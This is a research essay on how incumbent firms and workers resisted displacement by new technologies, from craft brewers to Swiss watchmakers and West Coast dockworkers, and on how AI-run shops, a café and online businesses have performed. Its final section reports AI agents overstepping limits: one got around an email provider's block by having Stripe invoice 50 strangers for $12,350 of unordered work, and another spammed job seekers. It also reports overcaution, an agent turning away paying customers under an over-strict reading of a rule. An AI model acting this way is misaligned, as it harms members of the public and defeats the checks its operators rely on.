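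New plants led the switch to electric power because an owner with a serviceable steam-powered mill would lose money by scrapping it early. The lead therefore went to industries that were growing fast and had to build anyway, such as tobacco, metal products, vehicles and electrical machinery. David compares old and new plants, not old and new firms. An established company could build a new plant, and a bank that cannot reorganize its branches around AI could similarly open a separate AI-run subsidiary.

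Forty years is probably too long an estimate for AI, because a firm can install software in days and does not have to wait for a building to wear out. But working out a new way to organize production could still cause delays, and many offices now resemble the factories that kept their shafts. In McKinsey's *The State of AI* survey, published in March 2025, only about a fifth of respondents whose organizations used generative AI said they had fundamentally redesigned any of their workflows.

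### How many firms use AI, and for what

Surveys give widely different estimates of how many firms use AI, mainly because they use different questions and cover different firms. For years, the US Census Bureau asked in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Around the end of 2025, it began asking about use in any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping.

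| What the survey counted | Where and when | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use in producing goods or services | United States, September 2023 | 3.7% |
| Use in producing goods or services | United States, February 2024 | 5.4% |
| Use in producing goods or services | United States, September 2025 | about 10% |
| Use in any business function | United States, around the end of 2025 | about 18% |
| Use of at least one AI technology | European Union, firms with ten or more employees, 2025 | 20% |
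| Active use, as reported by executives | United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published 2026 | about 70% |

The last figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), in which Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives. Many of these executives work at firms larger than the typical American business, which has only a few employees. Their answers are therefore probably closer to what the typical employee experiences, though the Census figures describe the typical firm better. AI use was still rising during these surveys, so the shares are probably higher now.

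Eurostat, the European statistical office, reports that 55% of large enterprises used AI in 2025, compared with 17% of those with 10 to 49 employees. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms used it more. Old firms tend to be large, which predicts more AI use, but their age predicts less. The incumbents slowest to adopt AI are probably old, small businesses, and in the study of New York credit unions, old, small institutions were already the most likely to fail.

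None of this measures how many firms let AI make decisions, because a company counts as an AI user whether its software corrects spelling or sets prices. The closest evidence is on AI agents and comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. In its November 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Only 23% said they were scaling up an agent anywhere, and no more than 10% were doing so in any single function. Even these figures overstate how many organizations let AI make decisions, because they include agents that only do routine tasks such as resetting passwords.

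Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly at work, but for an average of only about an hour and a half a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. This suggests that executives were still making the decisions themselves, and that few firms had become AI-run organizations by the start of 2026, although many had adopted AI.

### Effects on productivity and management

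In the same survey, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had changed neither their productivity nor their employment over the previous three years. Over the next three years, firms expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Executives are not especially good at measuring these effects, and small gains could easily go unnoticed among everything else that affects a firm's results.

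The best evidence on what happens inside established firms comes from an earlier kind of AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI in production became less productive and less profitable at first. Those that had adopted it before 2017 and survived grew faster later. This pattern of loss followed by gain is often called a J-curve, and Barnett and Carroll's process effect would predict much the same for any large change.

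The losses fell mainly on older businesses. Some abandoned structured management practices, such as regular monitoring of production targets, after adopting AI, and this change accounted for about a third of the older businesses' losses. They seem to have dropped routines that kept them reliable without having equally good replacements. The dip may be shallower with language models because they need less specialized equipment than industrial AI did, but the study ends before language models became common.

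Evidence on how AI changes firms' hierarchies is mixed. Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues found that American firms that invested in AI during the 2010s became flatter, with a larger share of junior staff and a smaller share of middle managers and senior staff. By contrast, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) that after early 2023, junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to firms that did not, while senior employment kept growing. The two studies cover different technologies and define adoption differently, so both may be right. If the more recent pattern holds, the first effect of generative AI has been to reduce the number of junior workers who would later have become managers, which is the loss of human skill that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

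### Renting the same technology as a rival

AI differs from most of these earlier cases because incumbents do not have to learn to make it. Kodak had to build expertise in electronics, and the typesetter makers had to design new machines. A law firm can rent the same AI model as a start-up, on the same day and at about the same price.

The nearest parallel is how drug companies responded to biotechnology. They had little of the new science, but they knew how to run clinical trials, deal with regulators and sell to doctors. New biotechnology firms had the science but little of this expertise. Frank Rothaermel studied 889 alliances between the two groups and found that established companies with more of these alliances also developed more new products. This may be partly because better companies attracted more partners. A study of cancer drugs, *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence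 Access*, argues that one should ask both how much of a firm's knowledge has become obsolete and how easily the firm can get hold of the new knowledge.

By that standard, incumbents are in a better position with AI than they were with most earlier technologies. If everybody can rent the same models, the models give nobody a lasting advantage, and firms compete on what they do not share. Incumbents have licences, customers, records and brands, while newcomers have no old routines to get rid of. AI looks more like the typesetter case in industries like banking and medicine, where the assets are hard to copy. It may look more like the aligner case in industries like translation or simple software, where customers can switch in minutes and sellers need no licence.

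This could change in two ways. First, the companies that supply AI models could compete with their customers or keep their best models for themselves. A biotechnology firm could rarely do without a drug company's sales force, but an AI supplier might be able to sell legal or accounting services directly. Second, some complementary assets may lose their value if customers also use AI to buy things. A familiar name or a friendly salesman would make little difference if software compared every supplier on price and quality, just as the old sales network mattered less when offices bought their own typesetters.

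Complementary assets also belong to the company rather than to the people who run it. A library of typefaces would have protected a typesetter maker whoever made its decisions, and a bank's licence and deposits could protect a bank run by AI just as well, if the regulator allowed it. These assets give human managers time to adapt, because a protected firm can survive adapting slowly. But they would also protect the firm through the disruption if its board replaced those managers with AI, so the incumbents best able to survive competition from AI may also be the ones that can most safely replace their managers with it.

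## What slowed or reversed displacement in the past

Complementary assets protected some companies from new technology, but other organizations held out with little more than loyal customers, friendly legislators or a strong union. Small brewers sold to customers the large brewers neglected, and Swiss watchmakers found buyers willing to pay more for less accurate watches. Local bankers and grocers got their states to restrain bigger rivals, and dockworkers made employers pay for permission to mechanize. Some of these defences lasted decades and others a year or two.

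### Room at the edges of a market

Carroll argued in 1985 that small firms can multiply in an industry that a few giants dominate, through a process he called resource partitioning. He distinguished generalists, which sell to a wide range of customers, from specialists, which sell to a narrow one. Generalists compete hardest for the centre of the market, where most customers are and where large-scale production saves the most money, and the largest usually win. But the losers were aiming at somewhat different customers, and Cherian George (2002) explains in an article for Stanford's business school that the winners may find it too costly to serve everyone the losers left behind.

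Suppose five large brewers, each with a slightly different beer, together satisfy 95% of a country's drinkers. After years of price competition only two are left, and their beers satisfy 85%. Both are bigger than before, but the number of drinkers who want something else has tripled, and small brewers can survive by selling to them. The model predicts that as the largest firms' share of a market rises, more specialists will open and fewer will fail.

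American brewing is the best-known case. Fritz Maytag bought the failing Anchor brewery in San Francisco in 1965. He knew he could not match the costs of a large modern brewery, so he charged as much as the expensive imported brands. *Craft Beer in the United States* (Elzinga, Tremblay and Tremblay, 2015) traces what followed.

| Year | Large brewers | Craft brewers | Large brewers' market share | Craft share | Import share |
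|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 42 | 2 | 97.4% | 0% | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 29 | 269 | 95.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| 1998 | 26 | 1,625 | 89.1% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| 2005 | 21 | 1,558 | 84.5% | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| 2012 | 19 | 2,347 | 80.3% | 6.4% | 13.3% |

As the model predicts, the number of large brewers fell while the number of small ones rose. The market shares give the model weaker support, because imports took 10.7 of the 17.1 percentage points that large brewers lost over the period.

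Carroll and Swaminathan (2000), in *Why the microbrewery movement?*, tested the resource-partitioning model on records of when breweries opened and closed. They concluded that the growth of small brewers and the dominance of large ones were part of the same process. Azar and Barriola (2023), in *Did the MillerCoors Joint Venture Strengthen the Craft Beer Revolution?*, ran a narrower test using checkout records from 1,088 grocery stores between 2008 and 2011, after the second- and third-largest American brewers merged. The average increase in concentration raised the number of craft brewers on sale by 11.59%, but their share of volume by only 0.04%. They also offer a simpler explanation than partitioning, which is that the large brewers raised prices by 1.35%, making newcomers look less expensive.

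Large brewers tried to win these drinkers back. George reports that some of their speciality beers were as good as the small brewers' and more consistent, but fans of craft beer wanted an authentic small producer as well as a good drink. The large brewers began hiding their involvement. Elzinga and colleagues note that the label of Blue Moon, a Coors brand, does not mention Coors. This preference for small producers is not universal. Carroll and Swaminathan found that people in Hong Kong associated home brewing with uneven quality and poor hygiene, and small American airlines have benefited from advertising their ties to large ones.

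Changes in the law, as well as concentration, helped cause the revival. Congress legalized home brewing in 1978, which is how many craft brewers learned their trade. It also cut the tax on a small brewer's first 60,000 barrels from $9 to $7 a barrel.

The craft brewing revival has lasted more than forty years, though it has stopped growing. The Brewers Association's *Annual Report Includes Release of 2025 Production Data* (2026) counts 9,578 craft breweries in 2025, with 481 closures and 300 openings. About one brewery in twenty closed, which is close to the usual rate for listed companies. According to New School Beer's *Major Revisions to the Brewers Association’s 2025 Industry Production Report* (2026), craft brewers held 13.4% of the market by volume and employed 191,000 people. The average craft brewery made about 2,300 barrels that year. By June 2026, the number of breweries had fallen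 to 9,344, according to New School Beer's *2026 Midyear Report on the State of the Craft Beer Industry* (2026). Total beer sales fell even faster than craft sales in 2025, so large brewers were not winning the customers back.

Part of the rise from 6.4% to 13.4% comes from a change in definition. In 2014 the Brewers Association began to count brewers that use some corn or rice as craft brewers, which added Yuengling, now the largest company on its craft list.

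Large brewers left niche markets alone because a plant built to make enormous amounts of one lager cannot cheaply make two hundred small batches of different beers. Human-governed firms might find similar niches in markets that AI-run firms dominate. But an AI-run law firm could write a different contract for every client at almost no extra cost. In services like that, AI-run firms may win unusual customers as easily as ordinary ones, and human-governed firms would have to rely on customers who care who is behind the product.

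### Selling something other than efficiency

The Swiss watch industry lost its old advantage almost completely. Quartz watches keep time by the vibrations of a crystal. The Japanese company Seiko launched the first one on the market in 1969, and it was a hundred times more accurate than any existing watch. It cost $1,250, but by the end of the 1970s Seiko was selling quartz watches for 2 or 3% of that price. The Swiss had built a quartz prototype in 1962, but their watchmakers regarded electronics as outside their trade and had little interest in changing their factories to mass-produce quartz watches.

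Works in Progress' *Watch men* (2025) reports that Swiss watch production fell from 96 million in 1974 to 45 million in 1983, and employment in the industry fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985. The industry later regained its share of the value of world watch exports, which was 55% before the crisis, roughly 30% a decade later, and 55% again by 2008, according to Raffaelli's *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (2013).

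Raffaelli attributes the recovery to a change in what a watch meant. He coded 700 advertisements by Swiss watch companies and interviewed people across the trade. He found that the companies sold watches as precision instruments before 1983, as fashion from 1983 to 1989, and as luxury goods from 1990. The relaunch of Blancpain shows how the luxury approach worked. Jean-Claude Biver and Jacques Piguet bought the dormant brand name in 1981 for 22,000 Swiss francs and boasted that Blancpain had never made a quartz watch and never would. Biver readily admitted that quartz kept better time, and one of his retailers told customers that a lord had no need to know the exact time. Sales reached almost 9 million francs in 1985 and 56 million in 1991.

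The advertisements are good evidence of what companies claimed about their watches, but weaker evidence of why people bought them. Raffaelli also describes a rescue that had little to do with tradition. By the early 1980s the two largest watch groups, which employed over half of the industry's remaining workers, were insolvent and relying on emergency credit. Their banks brought in a consultant, Nicolas Hayek, who merged the groups, automated production and cut Omega's catalogue from 2,000 models to 130. The merged company's great success was the Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch. Donzé, a business historian, explains the Swiss comeback by this company's strategy. Mechanical watches returned to growth only after the industry had adopted quartz and reorganized around it.

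The Swiss regained their share of the world watch market by value but not by units. Their unit share fell from 45% to 10%, and *The Renaissance of the Swiss Watch Industry* describes it as still only a tiny fraction of world supply. The value and unit shares imply that the average Swiss watch cost about one and a half times as much as the average foreign one before the crisis and about four times as much at the industry's low point. If the Swiss still made no more than a tenth of the world's watches in 2008, the ratio had risen to at least eleven. All these numbers are approximate because nobody has had complete world figures since 1995. Export value is also a poor guide to how many of the 56,000 lost jobs came back, since a company can double its revenue by doubling its prices.

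Independent bookshops in the United States had a smaller revival. Many closed after Amazon appeared in 1995, and analysts expected the rest to follow, but Raffaelli (2020) reports that their number grew by 49%, from 1,651 in 2009 to 2,470 in 2018. Amazon could offer lower prices and a wider range. Raffaelli spent eight years observing shops in 25 states and traced their success to strong local ties, carefully chosen stock and in-person events, which Amazon could not offer.

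According to the American Booksellers Association's summary of a talk he gave, Raffaelli said that the number of shops did not show whether the trade was healthy, because profits vary so much from shop to shop. The count also starts near the low point, so the 49% growth does not show how much of the earlier loss the shops recovered. Even in 2018 there was only about one independent bookseller for every 130,000 Americans.

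Both revivals relied on customers who valued something the more efficient rival did not offer, and some customers may value human work in the same way. That preference would protect human jobs more reliably than it would protect human control of companies. A company managed entirely by AI systems could hire Swiss craftsmen to assemble its watches, or a friendly bookseller to serve its customers, and charge the same premium. Customers would help keep people in charge only if they cared who sets the prices and chooses the suppliers, which they rarely know even now.

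### Laws that kept rivals out

For much of the twentieth century, American law protected local banks from competition with large ones by limiting where a bank could open branches. Jayaratne and Strahan report in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* that in 1975 only fourteen states let banks open branches throughout the state, and none let banking companies from other states buy local banks. By 1990 all but three states allowed statewide branching, and all but Hawaii allowed out-of-state companies to buy local banks. The federal Riegle-Neal Act, which took full effect in June 1997, removed most of the remaining restrictions.

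The number of banks fell quickly once lawmakers began removing the limits. The United States had more than 14,000 commercial banks in the mid-1980s and fewer than 9,000 by 2000. A severe banking crisis in the late 1980s and early 1990s also closed many banks, so the new laws do not explain the whole fall. Many of the rest disappeared through mergers, which left their towns with a branch but moved decisions about who could borrow elsewhere.

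Because states changed their laws in different years, economists could compare a state's growth before and after the change, using states that had not yet changed their laws to account for national booms and recessions. Jayaratne and Strahan (1996), in *The Finance-Growth Nexus*, found that income and output per person grew significantly faster after a state allowed branching. Banks lent to borrowers who made better use of the money, but did not seem to lend more overall. The Cato Institute's *Branching Out* similarly links branching reforms to higher productivity, which it attributes mainly to better allocation of resources rather than to additional lending or new technology.

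The comparison is imperfect because legislators did not choose the dates at random. If they tended to allow branching when their state's economy was about to improve anyway, some of the growth that followed would have happened without the law. Still, the result suggests that the old limits slowed growth throughout each state while keeping thousands of local banks in business for decades. Residents probably did not know that they were poorer as a result.

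Independent shopkeepers asked for similar protection from chain stores and got much less of it. State legislatures began passing laws against chains in the mid-1920s, usually taxes that rose with the number of stores a chain owned. When Time magazine reported on Louisiana's tax in the 1930s, 19 states had passed such taxes, the Supreme Court had upheld them, and chains had nearly a quarter of the country's retail trade. The total eventually reached 28 states. In a 1937 Gallup poll, 56% of American adults wanted chains in their state to pay a special tax, although 65% also thought big business was good for the country.

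But none of the most severe taxes took effect, and Congress refused to pass a national tax that both opponents and supporters expected to destroy the chains. It settled for the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which restricted the discounts that suppliers could give to large buyers. Many historians regard the campaign as a failure. The sociologists Paul Ingram and Hayagreeva Rao think this judgement is too harsh, partly because the campaign and the chains' response to it shaped each other.

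Because chains were taxed on each store, the taxes may also have encouraged supermarkets, which threatened independent grocers most. *A picture of the retail grocery industry during the Great Depression* describes how grocers were already moving to self-service and to larger stores that sold meat as well as dry goods. Suppose a chain owes $500 a year for each store. A small store with sales of $50,000 pays 1% of its sales, while a large one with sales of $300,000 pays less than 0.2%. A chain could therefore cut its tax by replacing six small stores with one supermarket.

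A law against AI-run organizations could fail in much the same way if it taxed something they could easily rearrange. It would also be harder to enforce than a limit on bank branches. Anyone could see whether a bank had opened an office across the county line, but an inspector might find it very hard to tell whether a company's human directors made its decisions or only signed them.

### Workers who could stop the machines

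Dockworkers on the American West Coast delayed mechanization until employers paid for it. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had won rules that limited how much cargo a crane could lift at once, set the number of workers in each gang, and required workers to handle some cargo more than once. These rules preserved jobs by slowing the work. In 1957, after studying the shipping industry's direction, the union's leaders informally decided to let employers pay to end the rules. The 1959 contract created a $1.5 million fund as a first payment.

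The full bargain followed in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which has two main parts, one on efficient operations and one on a fund for the workers. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* quotes the memorandum's promise that employers would be "freed of restrictions on the introduction of labor-saving devices". In return, workers received benefits to protect them from the machines' effects on their jobs and daily work.

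The union had leverage because it could close every port on the coast, and a ship that cannot unload earns nothing. When the bargain came under strain, its members went on strike in July 1971, mainly over the mechanization of freight. The strike closed the ports for a total of 134 days and ended in February 1972. Congress passed an emergency law to force the dispute into arbitration. According to Air Freight News, automation was again one of the obstacles to a new contract in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the two sides then reached a tentative six-year deal for 22,000 dockworkers at 29 ports.

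The agreement did not slow mechanization after 1960 and probably sped it up, since the union gave up the rules that stood in the way. Air Freight News credits the agreement with helping West Coast ports gain from the growth of container shipping, while unions on the East and Gulf coasts resisted and their ports gained less. Geography also favoured the West Coast, because much of the new trade came from Asia. The growth in trade also made the bargain easier to keep, since each ship needed fewer workers but there were many more ships. The fund was for fully registered dockworkers, and people who worked occasional shifts had much less protection.

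English textile workers had tried to stop machines a century and a half earlier, with none of these advantages. On March 11, 1811, armed workers near Nottingham attacked a workshop and destroyed frames that made cheap stockings. They claimed to follow a General Ludd, who probably never existed, and became known as Luddites. The movement spread to Yorkshire, where a new machine, the shearing frame, could do the work of croppers, skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds.

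The Luddites had few legal ways to resist. Old laws had regulated wages and apprenticeships and banned some machines. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* recounts that Parliament had repealed many of these laws despite workers' appeals, and that it outlawed trade unions in 1799. Most workers could not vote. Macmillan calls the Luddites' attacks on machines "collective bargaining by riot", because other bargaining was illegal.

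The government responded by sending troops, about 13,000 according to the reference publisher EBSCO and 14,000 according to Christopher Klein on History.com. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged about two dozen men. The main wave of attacks was over by December 1812. EBSCO partly credits improving economic conditions, so repression alone may not have ended the attacks.

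### Which defences held, and against whom

The table compares the seven cases. The last column gives the outcome for the older organizations or their workers.

| Case | What the defenders relied on | Rivals they had to face | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft brewers | Customers who would pay more | Large brewers and imports | New small firms won a lasting minority of sales |
| Swiss watchmakers | Wealthy customers and patient banks | Japanese manufacturers | Reversed in value but not in units |
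| Independent bookshops | Local customers | Online sellers and large chains | Partly reversed in number of shops |
| Local banks | State and federal law | Few, until the law changed | Delayed for decades |
| Independent grocers | Votes in state legislatures | Chains already in their towns | Delayed a little, if at all |
| West Coast dockworkers | The power to close ports | Few, since cargo from Asia needed their ports | Mechanized, with compensation |
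| Luddites | Secrecy and violence | Employers with the army behind them | Defeated within about two years |

The clearest reversals came where customers would pay for something the newcomers did not sell. Laws and unions delayed displacement or made the winners share some of the gains, but only within certain borders. A state could protect a small-town bank by keeping rivals out, because the bank's customers lived there. A Swiss ban on quartz watches would not have helped the country's watchmakers, who sold most of their watches abroad.

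Acting early seems to have helped the defenders. Limits on branches stopped large banks before they arrived in most towns, and the dockworkers negotiated while employers still needed them to load almost everything. The grocers asked for heavy taxes when millions of people already shopped at chains and liked the prices, and the Luddites attacked machines that were already running. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but there is good reason to expect one. Each year that a newcomer grows, more customers, employees and investors have something to lose if a government restricts it. If this holds for AI-run organizations, legislators would find them easiest to restrict while they are still too small to worry most voters.

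### The trades nobody studies

Swiss watches and independent bookshops are famous because they came back, and a collection of famous comebacks will make displacement look easier to resist than it is. Raffaelli wanted to explain how demand for a displaced technology returns, so he had to study an industry where it had returned. He mentions fountain pens, streetcars and vinyl records as similar cases, but they are also there because they survived.

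Suppose that 100 old trades met a superior rival and five recovered, all after turning their product into a luxury. If forty of the other trades tried the same thing and failed, the strategy worked for one in nine of those that used it, but a researcher who studied only the five recoveries would miss the failures. Over half of Swiss watch companies went under during the crisis, presumably including some that made beautiful watches.

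The banking evidence suffers less from this problem because Jayaratne and Strahan started with a change that almost every state made, rather than a list of banks that had done well. The support for resource partitioning also goes beyond a single success, since Carroll, according to George, sees the same pattern in airlines, auditing, music recording and newspapers. But studies of partitioning still tend to start with industries where small firms are doing well enough to be noticed.

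### When human labour is no longer needed

The dockworkers' power depended most directly on employers needing human labour. If AI systems and robots could load the ships, a strike would cost employers nothing, and they would have no reason to pay the union to give up its work rules. Workers in this position would need to bargain before the machines were good enough to replace them, as the ILWU did. Many office workers would find that harder than dockworkers did, because few of them belong to a union, and a company can move their work to another country more easily than it can move a port.

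Votes do not depend on labour in the same way. People who had lost their jobs could still vote for a tax on AI-run firms, and they would probably have more reason to. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served people partly because they needed people's labour. If so, a state that drew most of its income from AI-run firms might become less responsive to voters over time. It would also have more to lose by driving those firms abroad. The limits on bank branches lasted so long partly because the losses they caused were spread across many people and hard to see, whereas people would notice if their country gave up a large share of its growth.

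Most people would pay for a handmade watch or a book from a local shop out of their wages, so customers' preferences depend indirectly on labour. If income shifted from wages to the owners of capital, demand for human work might survive among the rich, much like the demand for Swiss watches. This could sustain some human-governed firms, but the Swiss recovered their share of export value with a far smaller share of the world's watches, and a whole economy could not support itself by selling luxuries to a few people.

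The 1960 agreement also shows that workers can give up control even when they have bargaining power. The dockworkers' old rules had given them a say in how employers ran the docks, and they sold much of that say for money and security. It was probably a good bargain for them. People with a strong position in the age of AI might make a similar one, letting AI systems make the decisions in return for a share of the profits. They would lose control even though they would be richer than the Luddites were.

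## How businesses run by AI have performed

Human-governed firms will need defences like these only if AI can run a business well enough to compete with them. In 2025 and 2026, experimenters put AI systems in charge of a few shops, a café and more than twenty online ventures. Most of these businesses lost money. The main exception was a group of office vending machines whose customers worked in the same buildings. AI has done better in simulated businesses, where customers arrive automatically. In one experiment, people would pay more for products designed by AI than for those designed by humans.

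### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Anthropic worked on the project with Andon Labs, an AI safety company that puts AI agents in charge of businesses to see how they behave. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, placed orders and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

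Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop.

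Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports that newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) largely eliminated loss-making weeks in the second phase. The business expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, but it was still very small. In one message, its AI chief executive reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64.

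Anthropic credits procedures for much of the improvement. Claudius now had to research a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Hannan and Freeman linked routines to reliability, and that link seems to have held for this AI-run shop too.

The AI chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It also approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A firm that uses the same model for both managers may therefore not get the second opinion that a second human manager usually provides.

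The improvement is hard to interpret because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period. Its employees had also grown tired of trying to trick the shop. But Anthropic also invited Wall Street Journal reporters to test the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated their machine into giving away its entire inventory, and it went bankrupt.

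Human staff still did a lot of the work in the second phase. They delivered goods and filled shelves, and Claudius needed a person to buy anything because it could not make payments itself. Employees also kept it out of legal trouble. Claudius and the AI chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

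By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more confident. He told Fortune (2026) that the office machine had done so well it became "a bit boring", and that he did not think humans could do much better. His company builds these agents, so his claim needs to be supported by a comparison with a similar machine managed by a human.

### A shop and a café open to the public

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, called Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm, both of which had to attract the general public.

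An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages the café. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes its first weeks, citing the Associated Press. Andon Labs gave Mona a budget of $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human baristas made and served the food and drink, and Mona sent them instructions over Slack.

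Mona was worse at running the café than at setting it up. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish used. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Andon Labs hoped this was mostly the cost of getting started.

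Seven months after opening, an AI-run café in Stockholm was still unprofitable, and start-up costs were no longer a good explanation. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November. On many days, the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

With so few customers, better management of supplies could not have saved the business. Suppose a café keeps $5 from each sale after paying for ingredients and spends $300 a day on rent and wages. It needs 60 sales a day to break even. With ten sales it loses $250 a day, and eliminating food waste would reduce that loss only slightly.

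Mona may have caused the low sales, for example by choosing a dull menu or the wrong prices, or the street may have too few passers-by or too many other cafés. Finding out would require having a person manage the same café with the same rent and staff.

There is less evidence about Andon Market, and it is no more encouraging. SFGate, a San Francisco news site, visited the shop in September 2026, and Slashdot's summary of the article describes a store that had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. One visit cannot show how a shop does over a month, but a shop's manager normally controls what it stocks.

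### Businesses that exist only online

An online business needs no premises and often no physical work, so it should suit AI better than a café does. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models $300 and its own computer, bank account, email address and means of taking payments. It told the models to make as much money as they could and let them run for up to 72 hours.

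The AI-run businesses made no money, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid to itself. Their websites attracted 11 genuine visitors. Together the agents spent about $360 of their $2,100 in capital. Running the models cost roughly another $2,800, or about $400 per business, which is more than each one had in capital. Almost every agent was idle for most of the trial, and one paused for over 40 hours in a row.

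Two of the agents used methods that would get a human business into trouble. Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked code for faults. After an email provider blocked it for sending too many messages, it got around the block by having the payment company Stripe email invoices to 50 strangers, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses and advertised a résumé service to them so persistently that one complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

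According to Slashdot, Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it was opening up Pion, the platform behind its own AI-run businesses. Pion may matter more than any single shop, because if it makes AI-run businesses cheap to start, people may start thousands of them. Such businesses could then spread even if most failed.

Andon Labs then used Pion for its largest trial with real money. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 businesses, five for each of three models, lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business started on November 30, 2026 with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and the ability to create more agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours. They were also supposed to exclude human help, but some agents passed tasks to a person.

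| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it did the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly. Ranking businesses by profit after three days favors this kind of caution, even though no owner would want a company that never sells anything.

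Claude Fable 5.2 came closer to running real businesses. It sold funeral programmes and the energy reports that American builders need for permits. Its five businesses lost $1,013 in total on revenue of $698, so they must have spent about $1,710, much of it on advertising. They turned 1.7% of ad clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to cover their spending.

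That calculation leaves out the costs of filling the extra orders and running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish. The 4% figure is also a demanding standard for a trial that lasted three days, from a Monday to that Thursday. A typical business has been open longer, and few human founders would have made a profit that quickly either.

### Simulated businesses

AI models make much more money in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, $15,515.

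The scores have risen quickly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 finished with $35 and the later Grok 4.7 with $10,537. The scores leave out the cost of running the models, but that cost has also become small relative to what they earn. GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428 and cost $104 to run for the simulated year, while GPT-6 Astra cost $810 to run. If real businesses could run on GPT-6 Sol, computing fees like those at the Stockholm café would be less of a problem.

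Even the best models still earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' own estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result. The top result among American models has risen by about $820 a month. At that pace, it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though progress may not stay that steady. The estimate fits poorly with Petersson's remark that humans could hardly do better, although he was talking about a different machine.

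Vending-Bench's most important omission is the work of finding customers. A formula calculates sales from price, weather, season and day of the week. The model never has to choose a location, persuade a stranger to visit or manage staff. Most of the real businesses failed at these tasks.

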